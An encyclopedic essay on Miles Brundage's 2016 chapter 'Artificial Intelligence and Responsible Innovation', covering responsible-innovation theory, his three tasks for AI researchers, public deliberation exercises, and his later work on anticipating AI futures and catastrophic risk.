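# Miles Brundage's "Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation" (2016)

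## The chapter and the idea of responsible innovation

*Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation* (2016) is a short book chapter in which Miles Brundage, an American researcher on AI policy, asks how people who do AI research should take account of its effects on society. He begins by criticising the literature of the time. AI researchers often argued for socially responsible research, but most writing on AI's social impact dealt with one field of application and offered little to people working in others. It was also piecemeal, with authors proposing or criticising one aspect of AI at a time, and the discussion stayed outside the work of research itself.

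His reference list gives a fair idea of what he had in mind. It includes Ronald Arkin's book on controlling lethal robots, a Human Rights Watch report against "killer robots", and a study of a robot exercise coach for elderly people. Someone working on general methods of planning or search could read all of these and still not know what to do differently in their own work.

Brundage's remedy is for AI researchers to borrow from responsible innovation, often called responsible research and innovation (RRI). This means steering research and technology by their social purposes and effects while they are still taking shape. Scholars of responsible innovation had worked mainly on nanotechnology, synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms) and geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate). Brundage drew three tasks for AI researchers from their ideas: weighing design choices,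 weighing applications, and engaging the public.

Brundage was a doctoral student at Arizona State University when he wrote the chapter. His adviser was David Guston, a political scientist who directed the university's Center for Nanotechnology in Society (Beckstead, 2014, *A conversation with Miles Brundage*). The US National Science Foundation funded the work through the Virtual Institute for Responsible Innovation, a project at Guston's centre. The institute aimed to understand responsible innovation and bring it into universities, governments and companies (ASU News, *ASU-led symposium at AAAS conference examines responsible innovation across cultures, political settings*). The chapter therefore came from within the field whose ideas it recommends, though Brundage also thanked people in AI for their comments, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

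The chapter began as a half-hour talk at St Antony's College, Oxford, on 22 September 2013. The programme of the PT-AI conference (2013), on the philosophy and theory of AI, lists it last in a session on morals. Earlier in the session, the organiser, Vincent Müller, presented a poll of AI experts that he had conducted with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Publication took almost three years. In his editorial note to *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2016) reports that 34 of the 103 submitted abstracts passed double-blind review. The authors then openly reviewed one another's full papers, and nine more were rejected. With invited contributions, the volume contains 33 papers. Brundage's, which the dblp bibliography lists at twelve pages, is next to last, just before Müller and Bostrom's paper on their poll.

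The chapter has had a modest reception. In November 2025 Altmetric's page for *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence* listed it with 59 citations and 44 readers on Mendeley, a reference manager. Its main successor is Brundage's doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where he applies the same ideas to AI at book length and tells much of their history.

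### Where responsible innovation came from

Governments were trying to foresee the effects of technology long before anyone used the term "responsible innovation". In the 1970s the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose forecasts were meant to help legislators decide what to fund and regulate. Congress closed it in the 1990s. Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham, in *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (2006), find two weaknesses in this early kind of assessment. Forecasts of a new technology are very uncertain, and the assessors treated technology as coming from outside society, so they could only propose policies to reduce its harms.

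The Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all of human DNA, took another approach in the early 1990s. It paid for research on its own ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). Fisher and colleagues call this the first federally funded programme of social research in the United States to build self-criticism into the science programme that funded it. ELSI scholars occasionally influenced policy, but they worked alongside the geneticists, at some distance from them, and critics widely judged that the programme lacked the means to do its job. Brundage told Beckstead more bluntly that the model was essentially to have some ethicists "think about things on the side".

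Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, gave critics of that model a chance to try something else. While Congress considered a large investment in the field, Langdon Winner, a scholar of the politics of technology, testified that reflection on social effects should be more closely tied to the science than it had been in the genome project. A 2003 law called for citizen panels and other measures, with the stated aim of influencing the direction of research. Two national Centers for Nanotechnology in Society followed in 2005, at Arizona State and the University of California, Santa Barbara.

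The Arizona group called its approach "anticipatory governance" and built it on three capacities: foresight, public engagement, and the integration of social scientists into laboratory work. Guston (2025), in *NSF CHIPS and Science Act Request for Information Response*, describes these methods as a way to handle emerging technologies in general. This breadth matters to Brundage's argument because he would have had little reason to expect methods specific to nanoscale materials to work for software.

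In Europe, the push for responsible innovation came from policymakers who remembered earlier failures. Stilgoe and Guston's handbook chapter *Responsible research and innovation* traces it partly to the public rejection of genetically modified crops, and to a Dutch plan for smart energy meters that collapsed over privacy worries its promoters had noticed too late. René von Schomberg, who worked on science policy for the European Union, gave an early definition of responsible research and innovation (RRI) in 2011. He later described it as a process in which innovators and the rest of society "become mutually responsive to each other", considering whether the innovation is ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable. One person whom Brundage interviewed recalled that von Schomberg felt research ethics had shrunk to the scientific community's internal offences of fabrication, falsification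 and plagiarism, and wanted scientists to answer to the society around them as well.

RRI then became a theme across Horizon 2020, the European Union's research funding programme. Von Schomberg and Hankins's *Introduction to the International Handbook on Responsible Innovation* also lists national funders in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States that supported RRI work. American policy changed less. Brundage told Beckstead that the field had not been very successful at changing it, and that the BRAIN Initiative, a large federal neuroscience programme, had given only lip service to social concerns.

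Brundage and his adviser, Guston, also studied this rise as sociologists. In *Understanding the movements for responsible innovation* (2019), which they finished in 2014, they used published literature and interviews to argue that responsible innovation is in part a "scientific/intellectual movement". The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross coined that term for a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. The term fits because supporters believe that many scientists resist thinking about the social context of their work, and because they have organised conferences, written letters to editors and founded the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, with Guston as its first editor. It fits less well because this movement also aims to change how governments and companies behave, while most such movements aim to change how scholars think. Brundage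 counts his own work on AI as part of the movement, so his chapter is best read as a case for bringing AI into a programme he already supported.

### The four dimensions

*Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013), the movement's best-known statement, appeared three months before the Oxford talk. It defines responsible innovation as looking after the future through a shared "stewardship of science and innovation" today, and divides the practice into anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity and responsiveness. Brundage called the paper the field's gold standard in 2014 and cites it in his chapter, but he did not organise the chapter around its four headings.

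Anticipation means exploring several plausible futures to act better now. It differs from prediction, which tries to identify the one future that will happen. A typical practice is the scenario exercise, in which participants describe several quite different ways a technology might develop, then ask which present decisions would work well in most of them. The exercise can be useful even if every scenario turns out wrong in detail.

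Inclusion means bringing the views and interests of affected people into decisions about research. One method is the consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology has used since the 1980s. A panel of lay people questions experts and then writes its own conclusions. The argument for inclusion draws a good deal on Winner, who reasoned that technologies, like laws, determine what people can and cannot easily do, and therefore need something like the public participation that makes laws legitimate.

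Scientists left to themselves may also frame a problem too narrowly. The usual example is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where molecular biologists drew up rules for their own experiments with recombinant DNA. Stilgoe and Guston report the criticism that the biologists treated recombinant DNA as a health and safety issue and did not address questions of economic power, leaving everyone unprepared for later fights over industrial biotechnology.

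Reflexivity means being aware of the assumptions and values built into one's own research. Most people find this hard to do alone, so one of the practices in the 2013 paper is to place social scientists or ethicists in the laboratory to ask researchers about their choices as the work goes on.

Responsiveness means changing what one does because of what one has learned from the other three. Stilgoe and colleagues' own case was SPICE, a British geoengineering project. Its engineers wanted to test a way of delivering particles to the upper atmosphere by pumping water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above the ground. The research councils funding the project set up a "stage-gate", a review it had to pass to get money for the next step. An independent panel assessed the safety of the test, and also whether the team had thought through the technology's eventual uses and found out what the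 public thought of it. The councils postponed the test after the review, and the project's leader later cancelled it. A dispute over a patent application contributed to the cancellation, so the case doesn't clearly show that the gate worked. It does show funders making money depend on questions other than scientific merit and physical safety.

The list of four builds on the Arizona group's three capacities, and its wording was not yet settled. *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, a companion version by Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, including Guston and Fisher, uses "deliberative" where the journal paper has "inclusion". Owen and colleagues also concede that responsible innovation "lacks definition and clarity, both in concept and practice".

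Brundage's dissertation records a harder objection from other scholars, that the framework offers limited help when the affected parties want incompatible things. A consensus conference can reveal such a conflict without settling who should give way. Brundage's own view of such frameworks in 2014 was fairly modest. He thought they were good for pointing people to the right questions and to some reasonable practices, which people would then have to adapt to each technology.

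### Acting while a technology can still change

All four dimensions assume that there is a time when reflection can make a difference. That time is hard to find because of a problem the British scholar David Collingridge described around 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, firms have invested, users have formed habits, and change has become slow and expensive.

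Advocates of responsible innovation mostly respond by moving the discussion "upstream", towards when funders and governments set research priorities. They are not asking for research to slow down. In *Responsible innovation*, a primer for policymakers, Valdivia and Guston (2015) distinguish their approach from both freeing the market to innovate and regulating technologies before they exist.

Fisher and colleagues doubt that upstream discussion is enough. Priorities are set too early, when nobody can foresee where the research will go, while regulation and consumer choice come too late. The midstream, their term for research and development itself, falls between the two. In their scheme, people upstream decide what research to authorise, people midstream decide how to carry it out, and people downstream decide whether to adopt the result. Fisher and colleagues admit that the scheme is too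 tidy, because results feed back into funding and users change what they adopt. But it draws attention to the midstream, where researchers interpret results, run into constraints and revise their aims. Researchers could have acted differently at each of these points, even if they see their decisions as purely technical.

Fisher and colleagues use the term "midstream modulation" for adjusting such decisions in light of wider social considerations. They expect it to develop gradually. Researchers already respond to social influences, such as funders' preferences and discussions in group meetings, without noticing. They have to notice these influences before they can deliberately steer towards a goal, and someone still has to specify that goal.

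Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that equipment, money and institutional pressure leave limited room for choice, and that engineers are trained to shut out broader considerations to make problems manageable. They think there may be few opportunities to change a technology's course, but many to become more aware of it. This approach suits Brundage's purposes because, if ordinary laboratory decisions are points of choice, responsibility can extend even to researchers who don't work on controversial applications. He thought the existing literature on AI had failed these readers.

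Fisher and Mahajan tried the idea in an academic laboratory. According to the summary in *Nanotechnology and society*, social influences affected engineering decisions there, and the researchers came to see that they could adjust those decisions. The conversations did not hamper the research and, in the investigators' view, added something to it. Fisher and Mahajan had set out only to raise awareness, not to change what anyone did, but one researcher altered several decisions anyway. This evidence is encouraging, but it is small in scale and comes from investigators testing their own method. It also leaves open whether the altered decisions made any difference to people outside the laboratory.

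## Three things the chapter asks of AI researchers

Brundage first listed the three tasks in the abstract of his Oxford talk, which appears in the conference programme, *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2013). He asked AI researchers for "ethically informed selection of long-term goals", for reflection on their choice of application domains and their balance of theoretical and applied work, and for "proactive engagement" with communities their research might affect. In the chapter, he rewrote the first and third tasks and kept the second almost word for word.

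The first task now concerned decisions in the "AI design space", the range of possible ways to build an AI system. This suits his intended readers better, since everyone who builds a system makes design decisions but few researchers get to choose their field's long-term goals. *Economic Possibilities for Our Children* (Brundage, 2015), a workshop paper that applies the same three-part argument to work, education and leisure, still discusses long-term goals, under the same heading as short-term design choices.

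In the third task, Brundage replaced "communities that may be affected" with "the public" and specified that the conversation should cover what people want from AI and what they need to know about it. This makes the topics clearer, but it defines the participants so loosely that a researcher could complete the task without meeting anyone whose life the research is likely to change.

### Design choices

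The first task, as Brundage puts it in his dissertation, is to ask how different kinds of AI could affect society and how this should affect current research goals. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook distinguishes four aims for AI: machines that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally. Researchers with different aims measure success differently, and Brundage claims in the workshop paper that the social results may also differ.

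His main example there is the choice between machines that complement people and machines that resemble them. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who write on the economics of automation, wanted governments to reward research on the complementary kind. A tool that makes a worker more productive still has to be used by the worker, whereas a machine with the worker's abilities can take over the job. They associated human-like AI with a shrinking share of the population in work, and therefore with greater inequality.

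The writer Nicholas Carr had a different worry, that automation would erode people's skills. He thought that understanding a job as a whole usually depends on doing the hands-on parts, so people are mistaken to imagine they can hand the dull parts to a machine and keep the interesting ones. He preferred automation that passes control back and forth, so that the person stays in practice.

The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson took the other side in 2005. He argued that some tasks people want machines to do require broad, human-like intelligence, so the field should return to building agents that have it. If he was right, researchers who build only aids for human workers will leave those tasks undone.

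Brundage does not choose between the two programmes but asks whether they would converge in the long run, since more intelligent computers might also be easier to work with, and vice versa. If they converge, Brynjolfsson and McAfee's incentives would achieve little, and it would matter more who deploys the machines and on what terms. If they don't, researchers' early choices could affect who has work decades later. Neither side resolves the gap between a tool's design and its effect, since an employer can buy a tool meant to complement workers and use it to get by with half as many. The first sign of a bad choice might be that workers can no longer do their jobs when the machine stops. A fall in the share of people in work would appear later and have many possible causes.

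Researchers also affect who can use their work. Brundage describes two extremes. In one, companies patent AI innovations and keep the necessary data private, and only experts understand the results. In the other, anyone can get well-documented code, demonstrations and tools for applying the innovation to new problems. He expects the first to entrench inequalities and the second to do more for people with little power.

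Most real cases fall in between, and openness, cost and usability don't always go together. Free code is little use to someone who can't program, while a patented product may be cheap and simple. Researchers can write clear documentation, but their employers usually decide what to patent. In 2015 Brundage considered openness only in terms of who benefits, and he later added a question about harmful uses.

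### Applications

The second task is to decide which domains to apply AI to, how urgently, and with what mix of basic and applied research. In the workshop paper, Brundage contrasts elder care, manufacturing and sustainability, which people had described as urgently needing AI and robots, with war, where many had said that machines should not make the decision to use deadly force.

Researchers have to ask Brundage's underlying question, what humans should do and what machines should do, task by task. Sorting whole sectors into good and bad uses of AI would miss most of what matters. The second example concerns one decision and leaves open the many other things an army might do with AI, such as scheduling repairs. Elder care includes both lifting someone out of bed and keeping them company, and a person might welcome a machine for the first and hate it for the second.

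Effects outside the chosen domain complicate the answer. If AI reduces the labour needed to make something, its price tends to fall and consumers can spend more on other things, which can create jobs elsewhere. Brundage adds that people must still be employable in those jobs. He also thinks education would become a more pressing application of AI if AI forces people to change careers or gives them more free time. He suggests AI could also help people cope with the growing complexity of everyday life. Such tools could help people short of time and money the most, or they could widen the gap between rich and poor if the rich monopolise them.

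Choosing between theory and application is harder on these grounds. Applied researchers can choose whom to help. Someone who invents a better general planning method might help far more people but has little say over who they are, because the same method can be used in both a care robot and a weapon. Researchers who move to theory are therefore still responsible for applications, though the applications are harder to foresee.

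Brundage gives no formula for the right mix. In his later dissertation, he found that nobody had systematically mapped where AI could do the most good. He wanted something like a "GiveWell for AI", modelled on the organisation that compares charities by their effects. Without one, a researcher has little way of noticing that a more useful project went undone.

### The public

The third task has two parts. Researchers should give people credible information that bears on their lives, such as how likely a job is to become automatable by the time someone has trained for it. They should also respond to what the public values. Brundage admits that AI researchers don't yet know everything the public needs to know. The future of a job depends on economics and policy as well as technical progress, so someone has to do the interdisciplinary research first.

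Brundage borrows his account of democratic science from Guston, who wanted institutions to be accessible, transparent and accountable, and wanted researchers to attend to social outcomes as closely as to scientific ones. Guston did not mean "settling questions about Nature by plebiscite". *Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation* cites work on both learning what the public thinks and explaining AI to the public, including a European survey of attitudes to robots, a study by Leila Takayama and colleagues of what "everyday people" think robots should do, and a talk by Buchanan and Smith on the responsibility to explain AI.

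Brundage offers the Danish consensus conference as a well-tested alternative to surveys, which mostly collect opinions that people already hold or make up on the spot. The conference gives a panel of lay people time and help to form a view. Before it opens, the panel reads background material and meets to decide what to ask. Experts then answer in public, and the panel can press them on anything unclear. Finally, the panel withdraws to debate and write a joint report, which it presents to politicians and the press.

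Because lay people set the questions, the conference can raise risks and values that the experts had not considered. However, a small panel can't statistically represent a whole country, and pressure to agree may hide a minority's objections. The exercise can also fail if the organisers hold it after the important decisions have been made, or use it only to reassure people.

### An illustration: a robot for home care

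The three tasks are easier to separate in theory than in a project. Suppose, for example, that a university team wants to build a robot to help elderly people at home.

The team first has to choose between a robot that does the chores by itself and one that works alongside a visiting carer and leaves residents to do what they still can. The independent robot saves more labour and is available at night, but the other does more to preserve the resident's abilities and the carer's job. The team also has to consider cost, because a robot that only wealthy families can afford won't help most of the people the team cited in its grant application. If residents stop doing things they could manage before the robot came, the design has failed some of them, even if the robot does every chore correctly.

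Next, the team has to choose the robot's application. Fetching a dropped pair of glasses is fairly uncontroversial, but deciding when to call a doctor is not. The team should also ask whether to build the robot at all. If home robots everywhere fail because they can't grasp unfamiliar objects, a few years of basic research on grasping might help more elderly people than another prototype would. That help would come later, though, and warehouse owners might benefit first.

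The team then talks to residents, families and carers, and tells them frankly what the robot can't do. Suppose the residents say they would accept a slower robot if it had no camera. The team then has to reconsider the design and look at other sensors, even though the robot would perform less well. If nothing people said could have changed the team's plans, the meetings were just publicity. The tasks are "interrelated", as Brundage puts it, partly because what the team learns in the third can force it to revise its answer to the first.

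### How AI research measured up

In the dissertation, Brundage roughly matches the tasks to the four dimensions of responsible innovation. He links weighing design choices to anticipation and reflexivity, weighing applications to reflexivity and responsiveness, and engaging the public to inclusion. But in the workshop paper he had asked researchers to be "responsive to public values and goals" as part of engagement, so responsiveness belongs at least as much to engaging the public as to weighing applications. Reflexivity appears twice, which fits his argument that researchers already make socially important choices without noticing.

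Brundage thought AI researchers were not reflexive enough. His main evidence was a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, whose respondents disagreed widely about when AI would reach various milestones but tended to believe, wrongly, that their colleagues shared their forecasts. He suggested that researchers concentrate on their next contribution and seldom discuss their underlying assumptions. The survey shows that many researchers didn't know how unusual their expectations were, but it's weaker evidence about the kind of reflexivity that the design task requires, since someone can misjudge colleagues' forecasts and still understand the values built into their own system.

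He reaches his verdict on inclusion by comparing two American exercises. In one, NASA wanted the public's views on several plausible options for dealing with asteroids. Its partners brought together a representative sample of lay people at two events and in an online discussion. Participants learned the basics, explored scenarios and questioned experts. The organisers prepared the introductory material carefully and passed on the experts' answers as anonymous text, so that a confident manner or a famous name would carry less weight.

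The White House also presented its 2016 AI workshops partly as public engagement. Brundage attended two and found mostly lectures followed by questions, with a narrow range of opinion about possible futures. What non-experts learned seemed to depend on the presenter's habits. Brundage had seen both exercises first-hand, but he was not a neutral judge, because his university took part in the NASA project and he had helped facilitate discussions at one of the project's events. Still, his criticisms concern features anyone could check, such as the format and the link to a pending decision. He also noted more serious efforts elsewhere, including public forums on driverless cars.

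Brundage observed that "inclusion" in AI had often come to mean improving the field's gender and racial balance. He welcomed groups such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI. But a more diverse research community doesn't give people outside it a say in design. He thought the harms of AI, such as biased CV screening and predictive policing, often fell on the least privileged people.

Brundage wrote that prescriptions for governing AI were typically "very high level" and remote from daily decisions, and he named his own 2015 proposal as an example. This is a serious admission, because he had begun by complaining that the literature offered researchers too little guidance. The three questions give a researcher topics to consider, but someone still has to turn them into a procedure for a particular laboratory.

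### What a public forum can settle

More recent organisers have avoided some of the weaknesses that Brundage saw in 2016. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The 503 participants formed nationally representative samples of the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the project.

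The method was Deliberative Polling, in which people receive balanced information, discuss it in small groups and question experts, and the organisers survey their opinions. Unlike a consensus conference, it doesn't require participants to agree on a report. Civil society groups and academics checked the briefing materials for accuracy and balance, and some answered questions in the live sessions.

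Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), people in both countries preferred agents to ask about their culture rather than infer it from their location or language. Participants also consistently prioritized knowing when they were dealing with an agent.

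Engineers can act on these answers to Brundage's question about what people want, for example by building an approval step. However, the forum's guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them, which left little room for the view that companies shouldn't build some agents at all. Neither the Stanford nor the Meta summary names a product or policy that a company changed afterwards, so the forum is better evidence of informed public opinion than of companies acting on it.

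Researchers can also organise such exercises themselves. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes one in French-speaking Switzerland. The centre, which is based at a technical university in Lausanne, surveyed 734 residents and convened 40 randomly selected citizens. Recruitment started from 7,000 random addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office. As in a consensus conference, the citizens wrote their own recommendations, producing 20 proposals focused on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. However, the centre can't oblige any government or company to adopt them.

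That limit matters for the objection from conflicting interests, which de Hoop and colleagues raised in 2016. Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens had raised the same problem a year earlier, while arguing that the concept of innovation itself should be rethought. In the home-care example, everyone could understand one another perfectly and still disagree, because a resident may want privacy, a daughter may want to check on her mother from work, and the local authority may want to pay for fewer visits.

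One reply is that some conflicts are less fixed than they appear. In the 2025 forum, participants' support for agents in finance depended on whether they kept the final say. Discussion can uncover conditions like this, which a designer can then meet. Discussion helps much less when one side gains only if another loses, as when a company profits from data that users would rather keep. Someone with authority then has to decide, and the three tasks leave open who that is. Brundage partly concedes the point when he discusses energy policy, where decades of careful analysis have not produced sufficient action on climate change. He suggests that diverging interests may be part of the reason.

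Alexander Buhmann and Christian Fieseler argue that AI's opacity also hinders public deliberation, because lay people can hardly judge a system whose workings even experts struggle to explain. The forum on agents partly answers this concern, since many of its questions didn't require understanding how the system works. A person can decide whether an agent should ask before spending their money without knowing how it chose what to buy. But how much supervision an agent needs also depends on how often it makes mistakes and what kind, and participants have to rely on experts for that information. Outside checks on briefing materials make a slanted account less likely, but they can't supply facts that a system's developers haven't discovered or won't share.

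## Anticipating AI's future, including catastrophic risk

The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation* does not mention long-term or catastrophic risk, but Brundage's reference list shows that he knew some of the literature on it. The list includes an article on the ethics of AI by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. It also includes the interim report of a panel on long-term AI futures, set up by the main American association of AI researchers. In his 2015 workshop paper, Brundage wanted AI researchers to help society anticipate a future with less demand for human labour.

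Brundage (2015) took up catastrophic risk directly in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is about machines that vastly exceed human intelligence in almost every area. He thought Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people can ignore the risks of such machines for now. He argued that even if the machines are decades away, keeping them safe looks hard enough to justify research today. He cited his own forthcoming chapter only to show that calls for building values into AI were not new. He added that governing AI more democratically might be important whether or not superintelligence ever arrived. He evidently saw no conflict between democratic governance and concern about superintelligence, but the chapter is not a plan for dealing with catastrophe.

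### Two research communities

Brundage had compared the two communities in April 2014, when Nick Beckstead called him to ask what responsible innovation could offer people worried about global catastrophes. Beckstead was then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Brundage later worked. According to Beckstead's notes, the institute often looked 20 or more years ahead, analysed the risks of a few technologies and made its own recommendations. Scholars of responsible innovation mostly worked on shorter horizons. They thought long-range forecasts had a poor record, so they preferred to build institutions that could adapt.

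They were also not very interested in existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A short time horizon can't fully explain this, because some of them studied the long-term effects of technology on social justice. Brundage said that social scientists typically found apocalyptic visions implausible and treated them as something to explain. He put this down partly to ignorance of the institute's arguments and partly to the many earlier fears that had not come true. Those earlier fears are a fair reason to start out sceptical, but explaining why people fear AI does not show that they are wrong.

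Brundage named two gaps in his own field. One is that technology assessment often studies median cases, while existential risk concerns the worst ones. A technology can do good in most plausible futures and still have a small chance of causing a disaster that outweighs that good. An assessor who considers only likely outcomes will miss that risk.

Brundage also knew of no framework for technologies that might let very small, unorganised groups threaten humanity's existence. Responsible innovation works through funders, laboratories and companies that can be identified and consulted, whereas a few people planning an attack will not take part in exercises such as consensus conferences. He thought the field's general frameworks might still help to reduce catastrophic risks, but could be insufficient in the longer term.

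### The dispute over speculative ethics

A debate about nanotechnology contributed a good deal to the field's caution. The engineer Eric Drexler had imagined machines that would build objects atom by atom, and the chemist Richard Smalley had argued that they could not work. Brundage told Beckstead that many of his colleagues took the episode as a warning against focusing on the distant future. They turned to nearer-term problems such as nanoparticles.

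The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the fullest case for this attitude in *If and Then* (2007). He described how people start with a merely possible technology (the "if"), move to a consequence that seems to demand attention now (the "then"), and forget the "if" along the way. In one of his examples, paralysed patients used brain implants to spell out words on a computer. Their speed rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and the draft minutes of a workshop projected that they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that spelling by an effort of concentration was not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there was no existing trend towards it.

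He also called ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not waste on incredible futures. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, gave an example of such waste. Ethicists were discussing privacy in a world where machines can read thoughts, but they mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which helps patients with Parkinson's disease and can also alter moods and even personalities. Ethicists who debate a promise also make it more credible, which may be why the most visionary promoters were the first to invite them.

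Part of this argument depends on whether attention to one area of AI research takes attention away from another. In his dissertation, Brundage describes research on the fairness of existing algorithms and research on long-term AI safety growing over the same few years. This is some evidence against the view that one must grow at the other's expense, although it can't show how much either would have grown alone.

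Nordmann's alternatives are also less suited to catastrophic risks. He suggests that ethicists study issues already present in research, such as honesty about promises, or wait for particular problems to appear, as they did with the toxicity of nanoparticles. Waiting makes sense when the first harms are small enough to learn from, but it is a poor policy when the harm is irreversible.

The editors of a book on nanoethics similarly replied that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this ignores the other work the same people could have done. Which side is right in a given case depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how long preparation would take.

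Nordmann reasonably proposed that people should first establish that a trend is real, or at least highly plausible, and then look for remedies, as he says they did with global warming. He thought AI failed this test. Bostrom had written that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption, and Nordmann objected that this turned a lack of certainty into a reason for concern. He was right that ignorance doesn't make an event likely, but calling the event unlikely also takes evidence. To get any further, both men needed evidence about how fast AI was improving and why.

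### The missing theory of progress

Brundage took up that problem in *Modeling Progress in AI* (2016), a workshop paper on what drives progress in the field. As he later summarised it, people forecast AI from trends in hardware, from the accumulation of data or particular algorithms, or from expert opinion, but they had no common model. Without one, nobody could turn even a good expert estimate of how quickly chips would improve into an estimate of what AI would be able to do.

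The argument over *Superintelligence* shows why such a model matters. Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. At some point, the system may contribute more to its own improvement than its developers do. If effort then rises in proportion to intelligence while difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty rises as fast as effort, intelligence grows only linearly.

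The critics Brundage discusses dispute different parts of this account. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology strongly affects its rate of progress. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suggested that difficulty might grow exponentially and stop machines and humans at a similar limit. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could outpace the rest of the world, because intelligence consists of many separate skills and no single change would improve them all. Brundage judged that Bostrom had shown that the possibility deserved research but had not settled the matter.

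Surveys of AI researchers could not fill the gap. In the dissertation, Brundage notes that researchers gave very different answers when asked for the year by which a milestone had a certain probability and when asked the equivalent question of how probable it was by a certain year. AI researchers had also failed to predict the direction of their own field. When they published a collection in 2005 on the next 25 years of AI, the contributors mentioned neural networks only once, in passing. Deep learning, which is based on neural networks, came to dominate the field within about a decade.

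Brundage contrasted the study of AI's future with that of energy, where a US government agency regularly gathers data and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a rigorous process for collecting expert views and reporting their uncertainty. AI had nothing like either, and people tended to write each new analysis from scratch.

### Trying out scenarios

From 2017 on, Brundage tried three methods for anticipating AI's future without predicting it. The first was scenario planning, which the oil company Royal Dutch Shell pioneered. In June 2017 he and Lauren Keeler, an experienced practitioner, ran a workshop in Oxford for 11 people. Most were white male experts, and Brundage conceded that the event did little for inclusion.

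The participants listed ways AI's future might vary and looked for two that were uncertain, important and open to influence. They chose the degree of cooperation between developers and the degree of "securitisation", meaning how far governments and others treat AI as a security matter. Small groups then outlined a possible future for each combination.

| | More cooperation | Less cooperation |
|---|---|---|
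| **More securitised** | "AI Arms Control": ransomware and attacks by small groups push governments to work together | Unnamed: states compete through cyber-conflict and drone warfare, perhaps with export controls |
| **Less securitised** | "Nice Happy-Clappy World": companies compete on products but cooperate on research | "The Market for AI": investors remain important and companies sell everything as a service |

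People had sometimes conflated the two dimensions, as if a world that took AI's dangers seriously had to be a world of rivals. Separating them allowed for the possibility of arms control. Participants also raised less familiar risks, such as AI that makes digital assistants or games extremely addictive.

Brundage had predicted that the workshop would make people less confident in their expectations, but average confidence barely changed, going from 58.75 to 58.59 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants did say they now considered a wider variety of scenarios or thought more about China. Choosing the dimensions took so long that nobody had time to turn the sketches into proper stories or compare them.

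He also checked whether two influential policy documents, a White House report and a paper by the legal scholar Ryan Calo, covered the risks discussed in Oxford. Neither contained the word "terrorist", and he took gaps like this as a sign that scenario planning was useful. But he had already run a workshop on malicious uses of AI that February, so he could have noticed this gap without the June exercise.

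### Asking experts

The February workshop was Brundage's first trial of expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting what specialists know but have not written down. He and Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, brought together about three dozen people from fields including cybersecurity, counterterrorism and machine learning. On the first day, speakers covered dangers such as terrorists arming drones and criminals automating attacks, and small groups discussed which risks deserved most concern. On the second day, participants turned to countermeasures and filled in a survey on which ones were useful and feasible. They agreed almost unanimously on some countermeasures but were deeply divided over others.

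The organisers and their co-authors then sent drafts to dozens more experts and published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2018. This work partly filled the gap Brundage had described to Beckstead, since it covered what small groups could do with AI. The examples he gives are serious but fall far short of human extinction.

The report predicted that people would use AI to fabricate media. People were soon making "revenge porn" by putting someone's face into a pornographic video, a use that had not been considered at the workshop. The general prediction was enough to justify work on detecting fakes, but not to identify the first victims.

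The second elicitation was a survey of nine people who attended the scenario workshop. On average, they expected broadly human-level AI in 2048. Eight described the AI community as mostly open and one as completely open. When Brundage asked how open it should be in future, two said completely open, one mostly open, two an even mixture and four mostly closed.

Brundage hypothesized that experts agree about the field's present norms but disagree about what those norms should become. The answers on openness fit this well. But respondents also disagreed about the present distribution of AI capabilities. Five thought capabilities were already highly concentrated, three saw an even mix, and one thought they were mostly distributed. Since there were only nine respondents, many of them from policy research, even the clearer pattern on openness is only suggestive.

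### A model that was never finished

For the third method, Brundage and David Kristoffersson wrote an agent-based model of openness in AI research, a computer simulation in which actors follow set rules. Each AI developer had capabilities it could share, such as algorithms, and others it could not easily share, such as hardware and skilled staff. Developers did research and shared some or all of it, which changed their levels of capability.

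Suppose one developer has a capability of 10, another has 20, and they share everything. Under one of Brundage's rules, both end up at the leader's level, 20. Under another, both end up at the sum, 30, which is too high if they already know many of the same things. A third rule gives each developer part of what the others share. Brundage found no existing work showing which rule was realistic.

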